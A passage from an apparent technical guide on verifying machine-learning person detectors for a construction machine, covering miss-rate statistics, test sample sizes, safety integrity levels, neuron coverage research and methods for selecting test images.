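where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The limit of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to p = 0.124, and the paper sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that value the formula gives 0.5 failures in 10,000. But if the network misses a sign in either all 12 images or none, the failure probability is 10%, or 500 times the limit, although the network still meets its requirement per image.

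The paper acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent. It defends assuming independence when setting requirements but rules this out when verifying them, which must be done on real sequences. A company that follows this method should therefore treat the per-image limit as a target for its developers and test the per-encounter limit directly.

### False alarms per shift

The camera delivers 288,000 images in an eight-hour shift, so a detector that raises one false alarm per 10,000 images will raise about 29 per shift. If the manufacturer decides that drivers will tolerate one per shift, the detector may raise at most one false alarm per 288,000 images.

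False alarms also come in runs. A jacket on a fence may trigger the detector in 300 consecutive images, but the driver hears one long buzz. The engineers should therefore count each continuous buzz as one alarm and report how long it lasts.

False alarms and misses must be measured with the same software settings. A filter that requires detections in both of the first two images reduces false alarms, but with 95% recall per image and independent errors, it raises the share of missed encounters from 0.25% to 9.75%. A supplier that reports misses without this filter and false alarms with it makes the product look better than it is under either setting.

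### Metrics that weight a miss by its danger

Several research groups have tried to include danger in the metric. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for cars that combines object and lane detection and runs from 0 (high risk of a fatality) to 1 (safe).

The calculation starts with how critical it is to detect each object. For vehicles, it uses the time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until the two paths meet, and converts it to a criticality

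C = 1 / (1 + exp(3 × (TTC − 2.5))).

The formula gives a criticality of 0.99 when the time to collision is one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. A near miss has no time to collision, so the researchers apply the same formula to the time until the closest approach, and a similar formula to the distance at that moment. They rate vehicles behind the car separately and use the highest of all these values. As printed, the rule makes a car that will be closest in one second highly critical even if it passes 30 m away. A pedestrian gets a criticality of 1 within a circle whose radius is the distance they walk in four seconds.

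The next factor is the severity of a collision. Published accident statistics give the probability that a collision kills or seriously injures someone, based on speed and age for pedestrians and on relative speed and direction of impact for vehicles. The researchers convert these probabilities to a severity I between 0 and 1. For a pedestrian, I is at least 0.8 if death is more likely than not, and at least 0.4 if death or serious injury is more likely than not.

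Each missed object then gets a weight w = C × I, and the object score is

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …),

where the c values are the criticalities of the same objects. The factors 16 and 4 are there so that several good detections can't make up for one dangerous miss. For this to work, the worst miss must come first. The paper's text sorts the weights in increasing order, which would put it last. Suppose a detector finds two cars with criticalities of 0.5 and 0.1 but misses one with a criticality of 0.9 and a severity of 0.8. With the worst miss first, the score is 0.30, which the paper classes as "very bad". With the weights in increasing order, the score is at least 0.84, or "very good". Anyone who programs the metric from the paper should check this point.

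A separate score rates how far ahead and how accurately the system detects the lane. The researchers combine the two scores with an average that leans strongly towards the worse one, then adjust the result, for example by lowering it if a missed object is in the detected lane.

In one of their examples, a car approaches a junction and the detector misses a vehicle coming from the left. Across 28 images, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across 4,995 images from 159 accident scenarios, the average F1 score is 0.97 and the average object score is 0.70. The researchers used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors, so the experiment shows how the metric behaves but not how safe any product is. They also note that safety scores and ordinary scores agree in most scenes.

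The metric isn't suitable for the construction machine. According to its accident formula, a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 5 km/h has a 14% chance of death or serious injury, which gives a severity of 0.11. If the detector misses a worker standing one metre behind the excavator, and nobody else is in view, the object score is still 0.89, or "very good". The formula is based on frontal collisions with cars, but an excavator can crush somebody at walking pace. The pedestrian circle is also too small. Its radius is 6.4 m at a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, but the earlier calculation gave a required distance of 7.7 m for the machine and an approaching worker.

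A machine builder could set the severity to 1 for any contact and enlarge the circle. The score would then help engineers compare versions and find the worst images, but not decide whether to release the system, because nobody can convert a score of 0.7 into missed encounters.

Other metrics fill some of these gaps. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a predecessor of EPSM, includes the time a system takes to detect an object. Gamerdinger and colleagues dropped that factor from EPSM because it correlates strongly with whether a collision occurs, so a company using EPSM has to report detection delay separately. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a metric based on simple geometric conditions for three-dimensional boxes. It addresses errors such as a box that fails to cover the side of an obstacle facing the car. The paper compares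 the metric with the collision rate in a simulation where the detector's output influences the driving. A company should ask for this kind of evidence before adopting any safety score, because a plausible formula may fail to predict accidents.

### How many encounters without a miss are enough

Suppose the detector has a true miss rate of p per encounter, and the testers draw n independent encounters at random. The probability that it detects the person in all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want this probability to be at most 5% for any detector that is worse than the limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

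n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1% the result is 299 encounters after rounding up, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. A quick approximation is 3 divided by p. The construction machine's limit of 8 in 10,000 requires 3,744 encounters without a miss, or about 187 hours of work at 20 encounters an hour. (Testing the complete product, which a later section covers, also involves the much smaller number of trials in German test principles.)

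The 95% confidence describes the test rather than the detector, and means that a detector exactly at the limit would pass about one test in 20. If a team submits five such detectors, each with a fresh test set, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

A test that allows no misses is also hard on good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 4 in 10,000, half the limit, would fail it 78% of the time. The testers can plan a longer test that allows some misses and gives the same protection against bad detectors:

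| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a detector at half the limit passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,744 | 22% |
| 1 | about 5,930 | 31% |
| 5 | about 13,140 | 57% |
| 12 | about 24,300 | 82% |

The team has to choose a row of the table before the test begins. If it plans for 3,744 encounters, finds a miss and then extends the test to 5,930, the detector gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

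*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* uses another formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any quantity with fixed limits. To estimate an error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001 the paper arrives at 26,393. That is manageable for a miss rate of about 10% per image, but the number grows with the square of the precision. Estimating the construction machine's miss rate to within 4 in 10,000, even with δ = 0.05, would take 11.5 million encounters. The paper itself calls the bound pessimistic and suggests alternatives. For rare misses, the calculation in the table is much more economical.

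### Why 10,000 images can be worth only 100

All these numbers assume independent observations, but images from one encounter partly repeat each other. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of images per encounter and r is the correlation between results within the same encounter. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images they are worth.

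If a test set has 10,000 images from 50 encounters, with 200 images per encounter and a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same encounter, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. The images are therefore worth about 100 independent ones. If the detector makes no mistakes, a tester who ignores the correlation will report a miss rate below 0.03% per image, but the corrected limit is about 3%. Recording the same 50 people for longer hardly helps, because even an unlimited number of images would be worth only 50/0.5 = 100 independent ones.

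Counting encounters removes this problem, but encounters on the same site are also alike. If 3,740 encounters come from 10 sites and have a correlation of only 0.01 within a site, the design effect is 4.7, and they provide as much information as about 790 independent encounters. If the system misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is 38 in 10,000, instead of the 8 in 10,000 that 3,740 independent encounters would give. Spread over 100 sites, they would be equivalent to about 2,700 independent encounters. An extra week of recording therefore adds more information on a new site than on an old one.

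The engineers can't measure the correlation from a test in which the detector misses nothing. They have to estimate it from an earlier version that made more mistakes, and assume that the new version's misses cluster in a similar way. The corrected bounds are therefore approximate, and a cautious company will test more encounters than they require.

### What splitting by condition does to the numbers

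An overall result says little about rare conditions. Suppose the detector passes all 3,744 encounters, of which 10% took place at dusk and 1% in rain at night:

| Encounters | Number | Miss rate that the test rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,744 | above 0.08% |
| At dusk | 374 | above 0.8% |
| In rain at night | 37 | above 7.8% |

The detector might miss one person in 13 in the rain at night, and the test would probably not have shown it. Proving separately that the detector meets the overall limit in each of the 729 combinations of conditions from the ODD would take 2.7 million encounters.

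The manufacturer can reduce this number by dividing the permitted misses among conditions. If rain at night accounts for 1% of encounters and the engineers allot it 1 of the 8 permitted misses in 10,000, the detector is allowed to miss up to 1% of people in that condition. Showing this takes 299 staged walk-ins with different people at different sites. The remaining encounters must meet a limit of 7 in 10,000 instead of 8.

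Each test has its own chance of passing a bad detector. If the team tests six conditions at 95% confidence, and the detector is exactly at the limit in all of them, the chance that it wrongly passes at least one is 26%. To keep this chance below 5%, the team needs 477 walk-ins without a miss in each condition instead of 299.

### How these figures compare with safety integrity levels

Customers will ask how a tested miss rate relates to a safety integrity level (SIL). Goldman and Tsotsos list the maximum failure rates for each level, and the last column here applies the approximation of 3 divided by the rate:

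| SIL | Infrequently used parts: failures per use | Parts in continuous operation: failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

A function needed 20 times an hour should be rated by its failures per hour. Permitting eight misses in 10,000 encounters allows 0.016 misses per hour, which is 1,600 times the maximum for SIL 1. Per use, the permitted rate is less than 10⁻³, so the function could be wrongly advertised as SIL 3, but the per-use limits apply only to functions that are used infrequently.

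*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes judging learned components by the failure rates in IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors. Its criterion uses the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and how many times per hour the function is needed. For SIL 1 and 20 encounters an hour, dividing the first by the second gives a limit of 5 misses in 10 million encounters. Confirming that limit would take 6 million encounters without a miss. A fleet of 500 machines working 1,500 hours a year would reach that number in five months, but the hours count as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure, and a missed person leaves no trace unless someone reviews the recordings.

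### The dispute over applying these rates to a trained network

Engineers also disagree about whether such rates mean anything for a network. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, the car standard ISO 26262 defines random hardware errors as unpredictable events that follow a probability distribution. A systematic error has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, production or procedures can eliminate it. For software, the standard deals only with systematic errors. The usual reason, according to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), is that nobody can directly measure the failure probability of software, so engineers have to assess it qualitatively.

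In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, argue for using the rates. They regard a trained network as a statistical model, like a line fitted to data points, which has a probability of error even when the program runs perfectly. They would therefore divide the SIL's allowance for random dangerous failures between the network and the hardware.

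They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. If the numbers in each group follow a known bell curve, the probability of error can be calculated from the curves. They call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. Nobody knows the equivalent curves for images of building sites, so the manufacturer still has to count failures. Braband and Schäbe estimate that this requires 3 million hours of failure-free operation for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and admit that such totals are hard to reach. Their SIL 4 figure agrees with the table above, but their SIL 1 figure is ten times higher. They conclude that assessors must analyse the model itself, which is much harder for a network with millions of weights than for two bell curves.

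*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* has a better answer to the objection that networks are deterministic. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, but the next image is a matter of chance. The failure probability is therefore the total probability of all the inputs on which the network is wrong. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) even suggests that learned components might have better safety cases than ordinary software, for which engineers usually calculate no failure probability. It expects the risks to be "precisely known", which is too optimistic given the sample sizes above.

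*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) disagrees, arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and that the problems are at least as great for learned models. It adds that a failure rate doesn't help find the design faults behind the failures, and that accidents can arise from the interaction of parts that each work as intended. For example, if the construction machine's detector works but the buzzer sounds so often that the driver ignores it, a test of the detector alone will show no dangerous failure.

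Standards bodies haven't settled the question. ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that the size of a test database for detecting people should follow from target failure rates and confidence intervals, which favours the statistical side. But the report has no table for converting a network's error rate into a SIL, which the certification company Nemko lists as one of the report's limitations. Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant thought it was too early to dismiss learning failures as merely systematic, while another doubted that they were deterministic, because of rounding errors.

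Much of this disagreement comes from people using the same number for different purposes. A detector that misses workers in white protective suits has a systematic fault by the standard's definition, since only a change to the design will remove it. How often the fault endangers somebody depends on how many such workers come near the machine, and engineers can estimate that frequency from a random sample of encounters. A miss rate is therefore meaningful as long as the manufacturer states which encounters it covers. The critics are right that it doesn't behave like a hardware failure rate, and the difference matters when engineers use it in calculations.

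A second identical relay provides redundancy because the two rarely break in the same hour, but two identical networks looking at the same worker will make the same mistake. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies failure rates to driverless freight trains and concludes that a single learned channel can't reach SIL 3. It proposes two statistically independent channels, with the train treating the track as blocked if either reports an obstacle. One option it mentions is two differently trained networks. If each channel misses 1% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 1 of 10,000 cases. With a correlation of just 0.1, they do so in about 11 of 10,000. Training two networks differently does not make them independent, so a company must measure how often both miss the same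 person.

A detector can also meet a limit on the average miss rate while putting some people at much higher risk. If 1% of encounters involve white protective suits, and the detector misses 8% of those people and nobody else, it meets the limit of 8 in 10,000 exactly. For a worker who wears such a suit every day, the miss rate is 100 times the average on every machine in the fleet.

The manufacturer should therefore report the two kinds of figures separately. It can give a performance level for the control hardware, and a miss rate per encounter with its confidence level, the conditions it covers and the worst result for any single condition. Combining the two into one SIL would suggest reliability far beyond anything the manufacturer has tested.

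## Coverage measures and the selection of images to test

Engineers need at least 3,744 labelled encounters to confirm the construction machine's limit, and the machine's camera records 1.44 million images in a working week. They have to decide which of those images to label and when the labelled set is varied enough. Researchers have proposed selection methods for choosing the images and coverage measures for judging whether the set is varied enough.

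### Neuron coverage in a network with four units

Neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* introduced in 2017, imitates the statement coverage of ordinary software. A unit of the network counts as covered if at least one test image pushes its output above a threshold. Suppose a tiny network has four units, and two test images produce these outputs:

| Unit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Covered at a threshold of 0.5? |
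| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | yes |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | no |

The coverage is 75%. To reach 100%, the tester would look for an image that activates unit D. Nobody has to label the images, which saves work, but it also means the coverage is 75% whether the network recognised the people in both images or missed them.

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25 the same two images cover all four units, and at 0.75 they cover only two. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, across eight networks, unaltered test images covered an average of 86% of the units at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

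*DeepGauge* (2018) refined the idea in several ways, which *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes and compares. The last column of the table gives each measure's result for the two images above, assuming that every unit's output ranged from 0 to 1 on the training images.

| Measure | What can be covered | Covered by the two images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | Each unit, by an output above the threshold | 3 of 4 |
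| k-multisection coverage | Each of k equal sections of a unit's training range (here k = 4) | 8 of 16 |
| Top-k coverage | Each unit, by being among the k most active in its layer (here k = 1) | 2 of 4 |
| Boundary coverage | The regions below and above each unit's training range | 0 of 8 |
| Strong activation coverage | The region above each unit's training range | 0 of 4 |

Each unit's range is divided into sections because different parts of the range may serve different functions in the network. An output outside the training range suggests an unusual image. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 sections per unit. An image covers at most one section of each unit, so covering them all takes at least 1,000 images, and almost any additional image raises the coverage figure a little.

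### Testing whether higher coverage finds more faults

All these measures rest on the assumption that a test set with higher coverage reveals more faults. Early support came from the finding that adding adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead the network, raised a test set's coverage (the next section covers altered images). But Chen and colleagues showed that adding ordinary images has the same effect. A set of 5,000 photographs had a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

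They therefore compared test sets of equal size. For nine pairs of network and dataset, they built sets of 1,000 inputs in which the share of adversarial inputs varied at random, with 500 sets for each method of producing those inputs. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and the adversarial share. K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more) in one of 29 cases and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, but it reached a moderate positive correlation in only five cases.

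Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised coverage to study its effects. They took sets of 100 images, divided evenly among the classes, and altered them with two standard programs for misleading networks. They added a term to these programs that rewards activity spread evenly over the units of a layer. By varying the weight of this term, among other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that misled the network. Only two were strong and positive, both from the same small network, and 33 were negative. Without the added term, 65% of the altered images misled the network on average, compared with 35% at the highest weight. Images in sets with higher coverage also tended to look less natural.

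The experiment's design causes part of this decline, because the added term competes with the search for errors. The result is good evidence against generating test images to maximise coverage, but weaker evidence about ordinary recordings, whose coverage rises without anyone altering the images.

A third experiment tested whether tests with higher coverage help engineers improve a network. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeats and extends it. The researchers split the training images into several parts. A program called DeepHunter randomly rotates, blurs or otherwise changes the images in the first part. The researchers add a changed image to the training data if the network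 gets it wrong and it increases coverage. They repeat this with each remaining part, which produces a series of training sets, each with at least as much coverage as the one before. They then retrain the network on each set and measure how well it resists misleading images.

Yan's team found that the quality of the networks didn't rise steadily with coverage, and Yang and colleagues found the same after adding satellite images and a larger network. They also retrained networks on errors that added nothing to coverage, and these networks did not differ significantly from the others on any of 11 quality measures. In both studies, programs that use the network's gradients (which show how to change each pixel to increase the error) found more faults than DeepHunter.

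These studies mostly define a fault as an altered image that causes the network to make an error. A machine builder wants to know whether recordings with higher coverage reveal more cases where the system misses a worker, but none of the three experiments tested an object detector.

### What can be said for coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but they don't call it useless, and they point out that they measured correlations, not causes. Researchers have also found that code coverage in ordinary software does not reliably indicate how many bugs a set of tests will find, yet many developers still use it to find code that no test has run.

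Yang and colleagues offer another argument for coverage measures. DeepHunter found fewer faults than the gradient programs did, but it found different ones. Retraining on the gradient programs' images did not remove these faults and even lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images. The faults also remained when the researchers restricted DeepHunter to changing pixel values, such as brightness and noise. A company that tests robustness with only one kind of program would therefore overlook some weaknesses. But DeepHunter may have found different faults because of its random image changes rather than its coverage measures, since the errors that added coverage were no more useful for retraining than those that didn't.

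A more basic defence of coverage measures is that coverage differs from the ability to find faults. A test set made up entirely of extreme cases might reveal many errors while leaving most ordinary situations untested. If coverage is meant to reveal gaps, it shouldn't be judged by its correlation with the number of errors. However, the tester must then be able to recognise what is missing, and an engineer on a building site can't tell from "unit D" what to photograph.

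### NLC and the 2026 review

Yuan and colleagues proposed a newer measure, NLC (short for Neural Coverage), in 2023. They objected that thresholds and sections discard most of the information in a unit's output, and that the older measures ignore how units vary together. NLC therefore has no threshold. For a layer with m units, it is

NLC = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|, summed over all pairs of units i and j,

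where cov(i, j) is the covariance of their outputs over the test images, and the covariance of a unit with itself is its variance. The values for all layers are then added up. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, NLC did better than the older measures.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because its value can fall when a tester adds images. If two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a unit, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the first two images.

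Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by updating the value only when it increases, but this makes the result depend on the order of the images. If +10 and −10 come first, the value is 100 and the other two images are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, it starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found differences of up to 10.4% between the highest and lowest values for the same images. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the total hides what happens in the other layers. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell from its value when to stop.

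The review's criticism of the evidence for NLC is less convincing. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 ordinary test images should score higher than a set made from 1,000 images with small alterations that left the network's answers unchanged. To challenge this, the reviewers created 101 networks with planted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. That difference is too small to show that the altered set is better, but the result does cast doubt on the assumption that it is worse. Two of the reviewers, Kim and Yoo, also helped invent surprise adequacy, a rival approach described below. The reviewers accept that NLC may be useful for comparing test sets or guiding a program that generates images, and describe the experiment on guidance as properly designed.

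### Coverage of the conditions of use

Testers can also measure coverage on the images themselves, without looking inside the network being tested. In input distribution coverage, a method described by Kim and colleagues (2023), a separate network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The method divides the range of each number into sections and checks which combinations of sections the test images include. According to their summary, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. However, the numbers don't necessarily correspond to anything an engineer would recognise.

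The operational design domain (ODD) provides features with plain names. The construction machine's six conditions have three values each, which makes 729 combinations, too many to test separately. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six conditions, and each choice has nine pairs of values, for a total of 135. Each walk-in covers 15 of these pairs, so about a dozen carefully planned walk-ins can cover them all.

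Suppose the test set contains 121 of the 135 pairs. Its coverage is 90%, and the engineers can list the 14 missing pairs. If one is a kneeling person in poor light, they can stage it the same evening. This measure shows whether the test matches the conditions the manufacturer has promised to handle, which is worth knowing even if coverage turns out not to predict the number of faults.

The measure could also reach 100% on a test set without steel cages, because the ODD has no entry for the background. It counts a pair as covered after a single encounter, which gives almost no information about how often the detector misses people in that situation.

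### Selecting images by uncertainty

Selection methods rank unlabelled images so that annotators see the likely errors first. The simplest rankings use the network's own confidence. For a network that gives each class i a probability pᵢ, *DeepGini* (2020) calculates

1 − Σ pᵢ².

If the probabilities for "person", "vehicle" and "background" are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the result is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, and the image goes near the top of the list. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the result is 0.04.

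The exact formula for ranking images by the network's uncertainty hardly matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, compared selection methods on 14 pairs of network and dataset. Their score is 1 if a method ranks all of a network's errors ahead of all its correct answers. The scores for DeepGini, an entropy formula and sorting by the highest probability never differed by more than 0.006. All three methods did far better than a random order. For one network that classifies small photographs, DeepGini scored 0.94 and a random order 0.53.

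When an object detector misses a worker, it often returns no box, so there is no probability to put into the formula. These experiments don't include that problem. The engineers can make the detector output boxes with scores far below the product's confidence threshold and look for doubtful ones. This finds a worker whose box scored 0.60 against a threshold of 0.65, but not one for whom the detector produced no candidate box.

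### Surprise adequacy and the Hyundai case

Surprise adequacy ranks images by how different they are from the training images, judged by the network's internal activity. The tester chooses a layer and records the outputs of its units for each image, which form a list of numbers called the activation trace. The distance-based version then has three steps:

1. Among the training images of the class that the network predicts, find the one whose trace is closest to the new image's trace. Call the distance a.
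2. Starting from that training image, find the closest training image of any other class. Call this distance b.
3. Divide a by b.

Suppose a network classifies a new image as a person, and the image's trace in a layer with two units is (0.6, 0.5). If the closest training image of a person has the trace (0.3, 0.1), the distance between the two is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The surprise is this distance divided by the distance from that training image to the closest training image of another class. If the second distance is 1.0, the surprise is 0.5, and if it is only 0.25, the surprise is 2. A second version of the measure estimates how densely the training traces of the predicted class lie around the new trace, and rates an image in a sparse region as more surprising.

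*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost Using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) describes an early industrial trial with the carmaker Hyundai, using a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as road or vehicle. The more surprising an image was, the worse the network tended to do on it. The team used this relationship to predict the network's performance on unlabelled images, and claimed that this cut labelling costs by 30 to 50% with little effect on the measured performance.

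The trial was valuable because it used a company's own data and task, but the saving depends on trusting the network's predictions. If the network classifies a worker in dark rainwear as background, and his trace resembles those of background images, the surprise is low and nobody labels the image.

Other experiments show that the approach can be unstable. Surprise adequacy's inventors also turned it into a coverage measure, which divides the range of surprise into sections and counts how many the test images reach. Chen and colleagues tested this measure with 1,000 sections. The density-based version had at least a moderate correlation with the share of adversarial inputs for five of their nine pairs, better than any measure based on counting units. But when they lowered the upper end of the range to the value that a tenth of the images exceeded, one correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 and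 another from 0.71 to −0.86. The user has to choose both this limit and the layer, and Chen and colleagues found no guidance for doing so. Surprise also worked less well on harder tasks. They attribute this to the calculation relying on the predicted class, because a wrong prediction means the image is compared with the wrong training images.

In the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the density-based version ranked errors worse than DeepGini in all 14 cases. The distance-based version was about as good as DeepGini, but it needs access to the training images and the network's internals, which the buyer of a closed network doesn't have. These comparisons used classification rather than road segmentation, so they don't refute Hyundai's result, but they do mean that another company should test the method on its own data before budgeting for a saving of 30 to 50%.

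### Selecting images by diversity

A list sorted by uncertainty or surprise often contains the same situation many times. In the construction machine's video, the 500 most uncertain images could all show the same worker over 50 seconds. Diversity methods instead choose images that differ from one another.

Geometric diversity, used in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, is the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the selected images, each described by a vector of features from a pretrained network. For two images with feature vectors scaled to length 1 and a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two successive video images with a similarity of 0.99 score about 0.02, while two different scenes with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.96. The method needs neither labels nor access to the network under test, so it also works for a network a company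 has bought as a closed file.

### Fifteen selection methods and three purposes

The broadest comparison so far is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They tested 15 methods, including random selection, for three purposes: finding faults, estimating accuracy, and choosing images for retraining. Their data were handwritten digits, steering angles for road images, film reviews and Android apps. Besides the original test data, they used five kinds of distribution shift:

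- corrupted inputs, such as blurred images
- adversarial inputs
- inputs from a later period
- inputs from a different collection
- changed proportions of the classes

Half the inputs in the shifted test sets were original and half were shifted. With selection sizes of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, there were 1,640 combinations.

Selection methods often did well at purposes they weren't designed for. Methods that favour diversity estimated accuracy better than methods designed to do so, and other methods also beat those designed for retraining at retraining. The kind of shift made no clear difference. Results for finding faults and estimating accuracy changed little with the number of inputs selected, but results for retraining fluctuated considerably. The best methods for finding faults were also slower.

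Zhang and colleagues recommend diversity-based methods for estimating accuracy. These methods may suit a developer who wants a rough figure from 200 labels, but they are not suitable for checking a safety limit. An error of one percentage point would be acceptable for many of their networks, whose accuracy ranged from 43% to 99%, but it is far too large for the construction machine's limit. An estimate from a set chosen for diversity also has no confidence level, because nobody knows how likely the method was to pick each image.

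Their way of counting faults is more directly useful. A hundred errors may all have one cause, so they grouped the network's errors by similarity and counted each group as one fault. To check that the errors in a group shared a cause, they retrained networks on 85% of the group's images. For the steering network, accuracy rose by an average of 87 percentage points on the rest of the group, but by only 19 on other groups. The construction machine's engineers could group missed workers in the same way, and would learn more from ten groups of two misses than from one group of 50.

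Retraining on selected inputs can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers added 200 selected apps to a malware detector's training data and tested it on data that included apps from the following year, its accuracy fell by an average of five percentage points across the selection methods. Engineers should therefore compare the old and new networks on data not used for retraining before adopting the new one.

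### Confident errors

All methods that rank images by uncertainty put confident errors at the bottom of the list. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks can be confidently wrong, and that the probabilities of the two leading classes are often close even when the answer is right. Annotators who follow such a ranking then spend their time on doubtful but correct answers before they reach the dangerous errors.

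The proposed remedy uses 30 copies of the network, chosen from those saved at different stages of training. It measures how far each copy's probabilities for an image differ from those of the final network. An image ranks higher for testing if these differences are large, or if the final network gives its two most likely classes similar probabilities. The method beat DeepGini in 13 of the 14 cases with unaltered data. The gains were small for images, at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger for text, where one score rose from 0.73 to 0.84.

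The method finds errors on images for which the network's predictions changed during training. If the annotators never labelled kneeling workers, the network may have treated them as background throughout training. Its probabilities then hardly vary, the leading classes are far apart, and the image stays at the bottom of the ranking. Whatever ranking a company uses, somebody must therefore also look at the images ranked low. The method also requires copies of the network saved during training, which a supplier may not have kept or may refuse to hand over.

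### Finding faults and estimating a rate

Images selected to find errors cannot be used directly to estimate the error rate. Suppose the construction machine's engineers have 10,000 unlabelled images, each from a different encounter. The detector errs on 200 of them, or 2%, but nobody knows that yet. A selection method picks 500 images, and the annotators find 100 errors among them. That is an excellent result for the developers, who would have found about 10 errors in 500 random images, but the 20% error rate in the selected images is ten times the true rate.

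The engineers then draw another 500 images at random from the remaining 9,500 and find five errors. Each of these images represents 19 in the remainder, since 9,500/500 = 19:

| | Images | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked by the selection method | 10,000 − 9,500 = 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Remainder | 9,500 | 500 | 5 | 5 × 19 = 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 105 | 195 |

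The corrected estimate is 195 errors in 10,000 images, or 1.95%. Simply pooling the labelled images would have given 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%.

The estimate rests on only five errors in the remainder, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.2%. If the engineers had labelled 1,000 random images instead, they would have found about 20 errors and had a similarly wide interval. The combination gives the developers five times as many errors to study without making the estimate less precise. This works only because the selection method is good. If the method had done no better than chance, the interval would be about 40% wider than with 1,000 random images.

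Such a sample is far too small to justify release. Even if the engineers had found no errors among the 500 random images, the other 9,500 could still contain up to 57 errors, a rate of 0.6%. Showing that the system meets the limit of 8 missed encounters in 10,000 requires thousands of randomly drawn encounters. Ranking can reduce that number substantially only if the company can show how many errors remain in the images it leaves out.

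Finding faults and estimating reliability therefore require different samples. The engineers can use a selection method to choose images for the developers and add the errors to the hard-case set. They should draw the sample for the miss rate at random, and record how each labelled image was chosen. Once the developers have retrained the detector on the 100 errors, the engineers need a new random sample to estimate the new version's miss rate.

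## Altered, generated and simulated test images

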